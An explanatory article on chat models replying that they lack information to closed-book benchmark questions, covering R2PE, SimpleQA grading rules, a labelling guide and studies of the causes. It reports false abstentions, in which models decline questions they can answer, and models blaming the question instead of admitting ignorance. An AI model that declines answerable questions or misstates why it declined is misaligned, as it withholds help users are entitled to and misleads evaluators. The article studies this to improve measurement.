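# "Not enough information" replies from chat models on questions asked without a passage, and their effect on benchmark scores

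## What the reply looks like and how researchers first ran into it

Researchers measure what a language model knows by asking it factual questions from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers, and counting how many it gets right. Chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, sometimes reply only that they lack the information, context or knowledge to answer. This non-committal reply is one form of abstention, which means withholding an answer for any reason.

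Many non-committal replies occur because the model lacks the answer. No model can be expected to have retained the birthplace of every film composer, and admitting ignorance is better than inventing a town. Other replies are false abstentions, in which the model declines to answer but gives the right answer when pressed. A benchmark that only counts right answers scores both kinds of reply the same, and the wording of a reply seldom shows which kind it is.

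### R2PE and the switch to GPT-4

One of the clearest early cases comes from a project on a different subject. In *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, Xu, Diao and colleagues (2024) studied whether the reasoning that leads to an answer can reveal that the answer is wrong. To collect a large set of good and bad reasoning, they put questions from eight datasets to six models, sampled five replies to each question, and published the results as a benchmark called R2PE. Two of the datasets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihop, consist of general-knowledge questions that take more than one step, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that director died.

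On these two datasets, one of the six models, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, kept returning replies such as "I do not have enough information", so Xu and colleagues eventually replaced it with GPT-4 for these questions.

They print eight of the replies. None contains the words just quoted, but all eight begin "I'm sorry, but", and five go on to "couldn't find", which suggests a search the model had no means of running. The shortest is "I'm sorry, but I don't have that information." One asks the user for more details. The oddest answers a question about which American writer wrote *Finity's End*. The model declined, saying that the book is a copyrighted text, then offered to provide information about the author, which was what it had been asked for. It is hard to say how common such replies were, because Xu and colleagues write "frequently" in one appendix and "always" in another, and give no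 count.

HotpotQA's questions are open-domain, meaning they are about the world at large and their answers do not depend on one given text. But crowd workers wrote them while looking at paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the dataset includes those paragraphs. A tester can paste the paragraphs into the prompt as supplied context, which makes the task largely one of reading, or leave them out and ask the question closed-book, so that the model must answer from what it learned in training.

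Researchers often ask questions without a passage because it is the simplest way to see what a model has retained, and it gives a baseline for judging how much a search engine would add. R2PE does so because Xu and colleagues took its prompts from earlier work on a method called verify-and-edit. In that method, the model first answers unaided, and only the answers that look unreliable are checked against retrieved text. The HotpotQA prompt therefore contained no passage, only six worked examples, each answered in the form "First … Second … The answer is …", followed by the new question.

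Some questions are unclear without their paragraphs. "Who directed a 2009 comedy released by BBC Films?" makes sense beside a paragraph about one particular film. Without that paragraph, an older OpenAI model named three different directors in five attempts. A "not enough information" reply would have been reasonable for this question.

Xu and colleagues suggest that removing the passages may have caused GPT-3.5-turbo's behaviour in general, but they did not test this. They could have given GPT-3.5-turbo the same paragraphs they later gave GPT-4 in another experiment, and counted how many of the apologies disappeared. The missing passages cannot be the whole explanation, because the other models were asked the same questions without passages and most of them answered.

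### Which models answered

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting base model can only continue text, so after a list of questions and answers it will write the next answer, and quite possibly some further questions. In the next stage, called instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with suitable responses, often with people or other models rating its attempts, until it does what a user asks. A chat model is a model trained this way for conversation.

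Two of R2PE's models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, were close relatives of GPT-3.5-turbo that used the older completion format, in which the model continues the user's text without conversational turns. Both gave usable answers on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihop. They were not base models, because OpenAI had instruction-tuned them, so instruction tuning alone does not explain why GPT-3.5-turbo declined to answer.

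Xu and colleagues publish counts of wrong answers, which allow a rough comparison. Here, the model is right on a question if the most frequent of its five answers matched the reference answer.

| Model | HotpotQA: right out of 308 | 2WikiMultihop: right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 91 | 374 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 133 | 402 |
| GPT-4 | 116 | 599 |
| Gemini Pro (Google) | 89 | 371 |
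| Mixtral-8x7b (Mistral AI) | 109 | 438 |

In the original counts, the column headed "GPT-3.5" holds GPT-4's results for these two datasets, as is clear from the scores elsewhere in the paper. The HotpotQA questions were also deliberately chosen to be hard, and an earlier model had got half of them wrong, so the low figures are a poor guide to the dataset as a whole.

The model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a near relative of the one that declined, got 133 of the 308 HotpotQA questions right, more than GPT-4 did. It seems likely that GPT-3.5-turbo could have answered a fair number of them too. But the two are different models, and Xu and colleagues did not report pressing GPT-3.5-turbo for a best guess, so the share of false abstentions among its replies is unknown.

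Readiness to answer could also lead to wrong answers. When asked whether the film *Navavadhu* came out before *The January Man*, text-davinci-003 gave four different release dates for *Navavadhu* in five attempts, and its majority answer was wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo, asked a similar question about two directors' ages, replied that it did not have their birth dates. This reply is arguably better for a user, but it was useless for R2PE because it contained no reasoning or answer to check.

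A sixth model, Mistral AI's mistral-medium, failed on the same questions in nearly the opposite way. It answered a HotpotQA question about the university posts of a Roy Shepherd, then went on to write its own quiz about Dante, the Battle of Waterloo and the Greek goddess of wisdom, as one would expect from a base model. Xu and colleagues left mistral-medium out of both datasets.

### The earlier report by "Zheng et al."

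Xu and colleagues mention that others had already documented the non-committal replies, and cite "Zheng et al." (2023). Two 2023 papers, by different first authors named Zheng, could match that citation.

In *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave a model a math problem, added its answer to the question as a hint ("The answer is near to 6"), and asked again until two answers in a row agreed. The worked examples in their prompt began each solution by repeating the hint. When a question had no hint, GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes refused to continue, replying "We cannot answer this question as the answer hint is missing". It could also decline when given more than ten hints. The problem could be solved without a hint, but the examples had set up a pattern that included one. When the hint was missing, text-davinci-003, which Zheng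 and colleagues describe as fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, made one up and continued.

The other paper is much closer in subject. In *Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?*, Zheng, Huang and Chang (2023) put 200 HotpotQA questions to GPT-3.5 without passages. It got 130 right, and 186 when they added the evidence for the answer. One question was about the Korean artist Chang Ucchin, born "during a time that ended with the conclusion of what?" The model replied that it needed more information. The researchers then asked when Chang was born, got a date, and repeated the original question in the same conversation. The model answered that Korea had been under Japanese rule, which ended with the conclusion of the Second World War, and the researchers counted this as correct.

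This is a slightly shaky example of a false abstention. The date the model gave was 1891, but Japanese rule in Korea began in 1910, so the second answer does not follow from the first. The model may have recalled the history once it had the date, or it may have made a good guess about a Korean of roughly that era. Shen Zheng and colleagues treat the case as a failure of recall, meaning that the model held the knowledge but did not produce it when asked directly. They attribute 6 of 46 factual errors to such failures and the other 40 to facts the model had never memorised. The 46 errors include both confident wrong answers and replies that gave no answer, and the paper has no separate count of the latter.

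It is not certain which paper Xu and colleagues meant. The use of HotpotQA without passages suggests Shen Zheng's. But they used Chuanyang Zheng's prompts and code elsewhere in R2PE, and that paper shows the same contrast they found, with GPT-3.5-turbo declining to answer where text-davinci-003 answered. Neither paper gives a decline rate (the share of all questions on which the model abstains), so the citation is evidence that the behaviour occurs, but not of how often.

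### Two other sightings from 2023

Researchers who came across the reply while studying something else tended to adjust the prompt and move on. In *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023) studied how the choice of worked examples in a prompt affects closed-book answers. Their questions had several right answers each, such as the films a certain screenwriter wrote. They note that GPT-3.5-turbo tended towards "lengthy and chatty outputs", and give the example "There is not enough information given to answer this question". For this model, they added the instruction "Follow the answers pattern". The instruction is about format and doesn't mention guessing, which suggests that they saw the replies more as a formatting nuisance than as a claim of ignorance. They give no figures from before and after the change, so readers can't tell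 how well it worked.

The other report of this reply is easy to mistake for evidence about closed-book questions. In *In ChatGPT We Trust?*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on 5,695 questions from ten datasets and sorted the reasons it gave for declining questions that do have an answer. The most common was "not mentioned", their label for replies in which ChatGPT said that the text gave too little context or that the answer options didn't fit. "No knowledge" was a separate and rarer category. They concluded that ChatGPT may be dishonest about its limitations, since it blames the question instead of admitting that it does not know.

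However, about seven in ten of their questions came from the six datasets, out of ten, that included a passage. When a model has been given a text, "the text does not mention this" is a remark about the text. It may be a misreading, but it is a natural reply and hardly amounts to concealing ignorance. Their printed example of a "not mentioned" reply belongs to a third category, complaints about the answer options. The question was a multiple-choice one about which brand of tweed to buy, and the model declined because it judged none of the options correct. The numbers are also small. With no special instructions, ChatGPT declined 28.6 answerable questions on average over five runs.

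Shen and colleagues' test set also contained 410 unanswerable questions, where declining would have been correct. The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT identified only 26.63% of them, and the GPT-4 version identified 14.29% of a smaller sample. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", which nobody knows, ChatGPT named Mozart. So a model that declines some questions it could answer may still guess at many it should decline, and a non-committal reply from it is weak evidence that it can't answer the question.

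Newer models have since replaced all of the models involved, so a figure for GPT-3.5-turbo predicts little about a current system. But evaluators still measured high rates of models declining to answer in 2026, and Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, which asks short factual questions without answer options, adds to each question a request for the model's "single best guess".

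## How to recognise and label a non-committal reply

To count non-committal replies, an evaluator has to label every reply in a test run. For each one, it helps to decide first whether the reply contains an answer, then note any reason it gives for not answering, and then check whether that reason fits the question. Only the first step affects the score. The other two help identify questions the model may know the answer to, which are worth asking again.

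### Replies that decline and then guess

Many replies fall between a non-answer such as "I don't know" and an answer such as "Wout Weghorst". In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) treat abstention as a matter of degree. A model abstains fully if it only refuses or says it doesn't know. It abstains partially if it declines but also gives an answer in the same reply, as in their example "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...".

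An evaluator could count a reply that says "I can't answer" and then guesses as an abstention, a correct answer or a wrong one. Grading the guess makes most sense for a closed-book benchmark, because the aim is to measure what the model has retained and a correct guess is some evidence of that. A user might instead treat the disclaimer as a warning not to rely on the guess. Wen and colleagues suggest a weighted score for such replies, but then someone has to choose the weights. Grading the guess and tagging the disclaimer is simpler and keeps both counts available. The grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also goes by the guess, ruling out the label "not attempted" for any reply that makes an attempt, "even random guesses".

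A reply can also lack an answer without being non-committal. Wen and colleagues class ignoring or reframing the question as a failure to follow instructions. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, separate "unsure" replies from those that keep repeating one string, and from those that are empty or only restate the question. Only the "unsure" replies count as non-committal.

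### SimpleQA's three grades

The most widely copied labels come from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI published with the paper *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). The examples below, from OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), are replies to a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

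| Grade | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The reply fully contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it | "Wout Weghorst" |
| Incorrect | The reply contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge | "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored", followed by an admission of doubt |
| Not attempted | The reply doesn't fully contain the reference answer and doesn't contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

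The grader is a chat model. Its prompt contains sample replies for each grade, followed by the question, the reference answer and the reply to be graded, and it returns a single letter. It has to compare the reply with the reference answer, so a phrase such as "I don't know" does not alone determine the grade.

In two of the sample replies, the model declines to name Barack Obama's children but says how many he has. The reply that says two is labelled not attempted and the one that says three is labelled incorrect, so a false detail can turn a non-committal reply into a wrong answer. "Malia." on its own is labelled incorrect, but a reply that names Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other daughter is labelled not attempted. By the written definition, "Malia." should also be not attempted because it contradicts nothing, but in the samples a partial answer is labelled incorrect when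 the model presents it as complete.

These samples appear in the revised prompt of SimpleQA Verified, the benchmark that Epoch AI runs. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) built it at Google from 1,000 of the original SimpleQA questions. To find out where the original grader was unreliable, they collected replies from several models, had it grade each one ten times at a setting that makes its output more random, and read the replies whose grades varied most. Some of these left it unclear whether the model had tried to answer. One question asked how many years Burt had worked in his department in the series *Severance*, and the reference answer is seven. The model replied that the show never states the exact number but makes clear that it was a very long time.

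Haas and colleagues then made the rule for hedged answers more explicit. A reply may mention several candidates, but it must eventually commit to one, which the grader judges. If it commits to none, it counts as not attempted. A reply that offers three possible pairs of names for Obama's daughters and ends "I'm not sure which one" therefore gets no credit, even though the right pair is among them. Without this rule, a model could gain credit by listing guesses. "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is still incorrect, because it asserts a third daughter.

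The revised prompt also has more examples of ways to decline and an accepted range for each numerical answer. If the answer is about 120,000, a vague figure such as "more than 50k" counts as not attempted. Haas and colleagues don't report how many grades the new hedging rule changed.

Other researchers often write their own version of the grading prompt, so scores reported as SimpleQA results may not be comparable. The version in *Cortex* (2026) labels incomplete answers "incorrect", and admissions of ignorance and very vague replies "not attempted". The reply that names Malia but expresses uncertainty about her sister could get either label. The *Cortex* grader also receives only a candidate answer extracted from the reply, so a disclaimer may be lost before grading.

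### The reason and whether it fits

Once evaluators label a reply as not attempted, they can record the reason. Most of the sample replies below come from the SimpleQA materials. The last is GPT-3.5-turbo's reply about the author of *Finity's End*.

| Reason | Sample reply | When the reason fits |
|---|---|---|
| No passage given | "The provided text does not provide any information…" | The question depends on a particular text |
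| Not known | "I don't know the answer to that question" | The model lacks the fact, which the reply alone cannot show |
| No live data or search | "Without researching the web, I cannot answer this question" | The answer changes over time or is newer than the training data |
| Question unclear or resting on a false premise | "I need more context about which Obama you are talking about" | The question has several readings or assumes something untrue |
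| Refusal on safety or policy grounds | "I cannot provide the answer to that question as it is a copyrighted text" | An answer could cause harm or infringe someone's rights |

Wen and colleagues sort the grounds for abstaining in a similar way, into the question, the model's knowledge and human values. In their formal version, a system gives each request three scores from 0 to 1, for how answerable it is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the request and response fit human values. The system should abstain fully if any score is 0 and answer if all are 1. Otherwise, the designer decides how to combine the scores.

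An evaluator can judge whether a question is answerable and whether it is harmful by reading it. "Not known" is the only reason they can't check this way, because it depends on the model's confidence. To check it, they have to press the model for an answer.

The wording of a reply is only a rough guide to why the model abstained. The survey lists five ways a model abstains: it says it can't assist, disputes the question, gives several views without choosing, answers cautiously because of a risk, or says it lacks knowledge or certainty. Several of these have nothing to do with missing information, so the evaluator should count them separately from non-committal replies. A reply that disputes the question can even be a wrong answer, such as "Barack Obama does not have any children", which is one of the samples that SimpleQA's graders mark as incorrect.

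Some benchmarks make it easier to check whether a non-committal reply fits the question. Each SimpleQA question had to have a single answer that does not change over time and was available by the end of 2023. A request for clarification or live data should therefore rarely fit, although Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. Some, for example, ask for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. HotpotQA questions are not guaranteed to meet these conditions when the tester leaves out the paragraphs, as the question about an unnamed BBC Films comedy showed.

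The dataset's own labels can also be wrong. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, tested a method for telling whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They found that the dataset had mislabelled the question in 26% of the method's failures. Their task included passages, so the figure doesn't carry over to closed-book questions, but it is a reason to recheck a question before labelling a model's complaint about it baseless.

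Even when a model's stated reason for declining doesn't fit the question, the model may have been unable to answer it.

### How simpler methods go wrong

Many evaluations compare strings instead of using a grader model. With exact matching, a reply is right only if the extracted answer equals the reference answer, so a non-committal reply scores the same as a wrong one. In R2PE, for example, Xu and colleagues labelled every mismatch "FALSE", including non-committal replies.

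A looser match, which looks for the reference answer anywhere in the reply, can make the opposite error and credit a reply that doesn't answer the question. One question in R2PE's sources was whether the director of *Apartment Zero* or the director of *The House by the Cemetery* was born first. GPT-3.5-turbo replied that it didn't have the directors' birth dates, and it named both films in the reply. One of those titles must be the right answer, so a loose match would count the reply as correct.

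Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. For badly formatted replies in StrategyQA, another of R2PE's datasets, Xu and colleagues removed spaces and punctuation, then searched for "yes" and "no". If both occurred, they left the answer blank. This worked for a reply that began "This question cannot be answered with a yes or no answer". But without spaces, the search also finds "no" inside "not", "cannot" and "know". If the code followed this description, it would record a badly formatted "I do not know" as "no".

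Searching for phrases that express uncertainty is also unreliable. One of SimpleQA Verified's sample correct replies names both of Obama's daughters and then adds "but I'm not sure", so a phrase search would label it an abstention.

The most confusing case in R2PE involves FEVER, a dataset of factual claims. A model has to label each claim SUPPORTS, REFUTES or NOT ENOUGH INFO, and the reference labels depend on evidence from Wikipedia. Xu and colleagues assigned NOT ENOUGH INFO to replies that departed from the expected format. A model could therefore refute a claim in its own words, omit the closing formula, and be recorded as answering NOT ENOUGH INFO. That answer would count as correct if the reference label was also NOT ENOUGH INFO.

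The FEVER prompt supplied no evidence for the new claim, so a reply of NOT ENOUGH INFO might mean that the model judged the claim unverifiable, or only that it didn't know. Replies with formatting faults also received this label by default. Xu and colleagues don't report how many there were, so the default's effect on R2PE's 1,000 FEVER claims is unknown.

Newer work sometimes uses a similar default. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), GPT-5-mini grades the replies, and if it fails to return a grade in the required form, the question counts as not attempted. A grader fault therefore raises the recorded rate at which the tested model declines to answer. A separate label for unreadable grader output would prevent this.

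### How far to trust a model grader

Wei and colleagues informally checked SimpleQA's grader by reading 300 replies, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with it on two. But in another check in the same paper, a human trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, and 15 of the 56 answers the grader marked incorrect were right.

The results are compatible. Because the trainer made few real mistakes, a small number of grading errors made up more than a quarter of the answers marked wrong. The same number of errors would have been hardly noticeable with the models of 2024, which got most SimpleQA questions wrong or declined them. Grader error therefore matters more as models improve. The check also covered only rejected answers, so it missed any wrong answers among the 944 that the grader accepted.

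Other figures are less direct. Danna Zheng and colleagues justify using GPT-4o as a grader by citing 98% agreement with people, but that figure comes from an earlier study in which ChatGPT did the grading. It also measures agreement on matching answers to a reference, which is the easy part of grading.

It is harder to judge whether a reply deals properly with missing information. Afrasyab (*Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, July 2026) took 50 medical conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message in each, and gave the rest to four models. A good reply would acknowledge the gap or ask about it instead of answering confidently. The same four models then judged all 200 replies. Their agreement was 0.65 by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

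GPT-5.5's rank depended on the judge. By its own judgement, it answered with undue confidence 14% of the time, which made it second best of the four models. The other three judges put the figure at 30%, which made it third. GPT-5.5 was generally a lenient judge, and after Afrasyab adjusted for this, its apparent preference for its own replies was smaller and no longer statistically clear. The panel's ranking stayed the same whichever single judge Afrasyab removed, so the main danger seems to be letting a model grade itself alone.

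The judges were also more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians, approving between 66% and 84% of a sample of 50 replies, while that clinician approved 52%. But the other clinician approved 70%, and the two agreed on only 74% of the replies, so there was no firm human standard to measure the judges against.

Afrasyab's judges assessed medical conversations, which differ greatly from closed-book questions, and they had no reference answer to compare with. SimpleQA's grader has one, which probably makes its three grades more reliable. Labelling the reason and whether it fits is closer to what Afrasyab's judges had to decide, so an evaluator should expect more disagreement about those labels.

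### A short labelling guide

1. If the reply commits to an answer, grade that answer as correct or incorrect, whatever hedges surround it. Tag any disclaimer.
2. If the reply commits to nothing and contradicts nothing in the reference answer, label it not attempted.
3. Give empty, garbled and off-topic replies a label of their own, and do the same for unreadable output from the grader.
4. For each reply labelled not attempted, record the reason. Keep safety refusals out of the count of non-committal replies.
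5. Record whether the reason fits the question: yes, no or can't tell. For "not known", the entry is always "can't tell".
6. Don't let a model be the only judge of its own replies, and have a person read a sample, especially those on the border between incorrect and not attempted.

The replies below about Guzmán and *Severance* come from Haas and colleagues' tests, the one about Obama comes from their grading prompt, and the one about the two films comes from R2PE. The football reply is invented but follows the pattern of Wen and colleagues' example.

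| Question and reference answer | Reply | Grade | Reason and fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán, born in 1988 (Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo) | "I was unable to find" such a player in the major databases | Not attempted | No live data or search. Doesn't fit: the answer is not new, and the model had no databases to search |
| Which film's director was born first, *Apartment Zero* or *The House by the Cemetery*? | "I don't have the specific birth dates" | Not attempted, although the reply names both films | Not known. Can't tell |
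| Which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina? (Wout Weghorst) | "I can't answer that, but I suppose it was Wout Weghorst" | Correct, with a tag for the disclaimer | None needed |
| Names of Barack Obama's children (Malia and Sasha) | Doesn't know the names, but "Barack Obama has three children" | Incorrect, because he has two | None needed |
| How many years did Burt work in his department in *Severance*? (7) | "a precise number of years isn't provided" | Not attempted, but a person should check it, since the reply comes close to denying the reference answer | False premise. Doesn't fit if the reference answer is right |

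## Why removing the passage may trigger the reply

Xu and colleagues suspected that the missing paragraphs caused GPT-3.5-turbo's apologies. But removing a passage changes several things at once. The model has less information, the prompt no longer looks like a reading exercise, and any instruction to "use the text" no longer refers to anything. At least five explanations fit the non-committal replies, and they make different predictions.

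| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | Declines cluster on obscure facts, and a forced guess does no better than chance |
| Training on reading tasks, where "not in the passage" can be the right answer | Replies complain of missing text, and become more common the more a prompt resembles a reading task |
| Training to decline unfamiliar questions | Chat models decline more than their base models, with false abstentions near the edge of what the model knows |
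| Prompt wording that presupposes a text | Most declines disappear when the prompt asks for an answer from memory |
| Caution about facts that change | Declines cluster on current affairs, and replies mention dates or searches |

Several of these can be true of the same model, and evidence for one seldom rules out another.

### Lack of knowledge

Models lack many of the facts they need to answer these questions, which is why GPT-3.5 got far more HotpotQA questions right when Shen Zheng and colleagues gave it the evidence.

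Models also tend to decline more often when they are less likely to know the answer. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, asked small chat models which disease a drug treats, or which disease rules the drug out. Each question offered five diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". They sorted the facts by whether the drug's Wikipedia article and related medical abstracts name the disease. Without a passage, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B declined 22% of the questions whose answer appears in those texts and got 60% right. Where the texts mention neither the disease nor its broader family, it declined 59% and got 25% right. Facts missing from reference texts are probably rare in training data too, so we would expect this pattern if the model declines when it doesn't know the answer.

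However, OLMo 2 7B, a model of similar size from the Allen Institute for AI, declined only 11% of the questions on omitted facts and answered 38% of them correctly. Some of those correct answers were luck, since guessing at random among five diseases would get 20% right, but the two models seem to have had similar knowledge, and their decline rates differed fivefold. In R2PE, too, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct gave usable answers to the kind of question that its chat counterpart declined. Lack of knowledge is part of the explanation, but models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how readily they decline.

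### Habits from reading tasks

Many reading datasets include questions that the passage can't answer. In SQuAD2, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, they make up half of the test questions. The designers altered questions, for example by swapping a name, until the paragraph no longer contained the answer. A model trained on such data learns to reply "unanswerable" when the passage lacks the answer. It may then give the same reply when there is no passage, even if it could answer from memory.

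The clearest sign of such a habit comes from Wen, Howe and Wang (2024), in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*. They tested six models on questions from four reading datasets, with the right passage, with no passage, and with a passage from another question. Google had tuned one of the models, Flan-T5, on a large collection of datasets that includes SQuAD2. Flan-T5 declined to answer 4% of SQuAD2's answerable questions with the passage and 96% without it. On PubmedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical research, it declined none either way. Flan-T5 is unlikely to have known more about medical research than about the Wikipedia content covered by SQuAD2, so the difference probably reflects what it had learned about each kind of task.

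The prompt may have contributed to these replies. The version that Wen, Howe and Wang print tells the model to answer "using following documents" and to reply "Unanswerable" when unsure. With the documents removed, Flan-T5 was still told to use them and still had "Unanswerable" as an accepted reply.

The evidence is weaker for GPT-3.5-turbo because OpenAI has not published the model's training data. Training on reading or search tasks could explain replies that the model "couldn't find" something. But nothing in R2PE's prompt suggested a reading task, so if training on reading tasks caused those replies, the question alone must have been enough to trigger them.

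### Training to decline

Developers also deliberately train models to decline some questions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one method. Meta's researchers had Llama 3 write a factual question about a snippet of training text, answer it several times, and grade the answers against the snippet for correctness and informativeness. If the answers were informative but consistently wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, which became a training example. The aim was for the model to decline questions unless it knows the answer.

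These examples look just like closed-book questions, since only the grading step needs the snippet. The method could also produce false abstentions. A model might fail on every sample but recall the fact when someone words the question differently. It might also generalise too far, from refusing questions about one minor film director to refusing questions about directors it knows.

Training on refusals doesn't always make a model decline more, though. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small Mistral model on 2,000 questions with retrieved text, after changing the answers to 400 of them to "I don't know". Before tuning, the model declined about 10% of test questions. The tuned models declined between 0.8% and 2.2%, while a model tuned on the true answers alone declined none. The 400 refusals therefore had some effect, but the 1,600 real answers evidently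 had a stronger one in the opposite direction. This was a brief fine-tuning run with text supplied, so it is weak evidence of how a developer's full training programme affects closed-book answers.

### Prompt wording and changing facts

If a prompt tells the model to rely on a text, the model may be following the prompt when it declines to answer without that text. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of questions without retrieved text and 18.6% with it. Adding the text lowered the rate from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. The question-answering prompts in their paper tell the model to use "only the provided search results". If they kept that instruction when they removed the results, the models that declined were following it.

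Joren and colleagues offer another explanation for Gemini's 100%. That figure comes from FreshQA, a dataset with many questions whose answers change over time, and it is reasonable for a model that can't look things up to decline those. The GPT-4o figure seems to come from a different dataset, since no whole number of FreshQA's 452 questions rounds to 34.4%, so the three models' rates can't safely be compared. On HotpotQA, where most answers stay the same, GPT-4o got 48% right without retrieved text, so whatever prompt it received there did not stop it from answering.

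Caution about facts that change over time can explain few of the replies in R2PE, because the questions mostly ask about fixed facts, such as two directors' dates of birth or who wrote a novel.

### Declining as the default

Researchers at Anthropic have also looked for the mechanism inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used a method they call circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They describe the model's internal activity in terms of features, which are patterns that each tend to correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular city. They then trace how features strengthen or weaken one another as the model produces a reply.

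"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines factual questions by default. Features that amount to "can't answer" are active from the start of a conversation. When a question names something the model knows well, features that signal a known entity become active and suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers. When the name is unfamiliar, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model declines.

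Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates this with two names. Claude answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, whose name it doesn't recognise. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude said that he plays chess.

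Earlier work on Google's Gemma 2 models supports this. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into distinct directions. Some directions indicated whether the model recognised a film or an athlete as one it could recall facts about. They trained the autoencoders on the base model, but altering activity along these directions also changed whether the chat model refused. They suggest that chat training reused a mechanism the base model already had. If so, refusals would be fairly easy to teach, because training would only have to link a lack of recognition to refusal.

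A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for, and Lindsey and colleagues describe errors in which it then invents an answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude recognised his name, which switched off its default of declining to answer, and it named a well-known paper that Karpathy didn't write.

The opposite misfire would produce a false abstention. The model would have the fact, but the name would not activate the "known entity" features strongly enough to suppress the default. This is an inference from the mechanism, since the examples that Lindsey and colleagues analyse show the model answering when it lacks the fact. Multi-step questions seem especially vulnerable. A question about which of two films had the older director names the films but not the directors, so the model may get no early signal that it has information about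 the directors.

Ferrando and colleagues also found that the recognition directions disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the position where the model produces its next word. If a misfire stops the model from recognising a name, the model might therefore fail to retrieve a fact it learned in training, rather than retrieve the fact and withhold it.

The wording around a question can also make a model more likely to decline to answer. An entry in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread analyzes a prompt that has the model play a preschool student. The role strengthened an "I don't know" feature, although the model could answer the question when it wasn't playing the role. A prompt that resembles a reading exercise with the text missing might have a similar effect, but the role-play example doesn't test that.

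None of this work isolates the missing passage as a cause, but it does show why false abstentions might be more common closed-book. Without a passage, the model has to rely on recognizing the subject itself, which can fail. The evidence comes from a few 2024 models, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The effect of an "Unknown" option

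Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested how far one small change to a prompt can raise the decline rate. They mainly used 1,000 logic items from two datasets, FLD and FOLIO. Each item gives premises and a conclusion, and the model has to say whether the conclusion is true or false. They ran the items with these two options and then again with "Unknown" as a third. Every item had a definite answer, so "Unknown" was always wrong.

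Adding "Unknown" as an answer option lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points across DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The models chose it for 34.5% of the items. GPT-5.4-nano did worst, dropping from 61.9% to 23.2% on FLD, while Gemini's accuracy on FOLIO fell only from 88.0% to 79.2%. Moving the option or labelling the answers A, B and C made little difference. The choice was also fairly stable. When the researchers re-asked the declined items three times, the models chose "Unknown" every time for 66.1% of them.

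"Indeterminate" and "I don't know" had much the same effect as "Unknown", and so did the random words "Triangular" and "Cerulean", which changed the decline rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it couldn't determine the truth value and would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that models may have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstention. A more charitable reading of the "Cerulean" reply is that the model assumed the third option in a true-or-false task meant something and reasonably guessed "neither".

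The researchers then removed the option and asked the declined items again. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If a model solved some of these items and guessed on the rest, it would have to solve about 32% of them to score 66%, since it would guess half of the remaining 68% correctly. On that estimate, the models could work out the answer to about a third of the declined items and were uncertain about the others. Ling and colleagues' description of the declined items as ones the models can answer correctly is too strong for most of them.

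Removing the "Unknown" option also made the task easier. Both datasets contain other items for which "Unknown" is the right answer. When that option is available, the model has to decide whether the premises settle the matter, and this added difficulty may account for some of the lost accuracy. With only "True" and "False" available, the model can assume that the premises settle it and pick the more likely answer. The models also chose "Unknown" far more often for the items where it was correct, so they were not choosing it blindly.

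When asked why they had declined, the models described the item as unanswerable in 94.6% to 100% of cases, rather than describing themselves as unable to answer it. This is a good reason not to take a model's explanation for a non-committal reply at face value.

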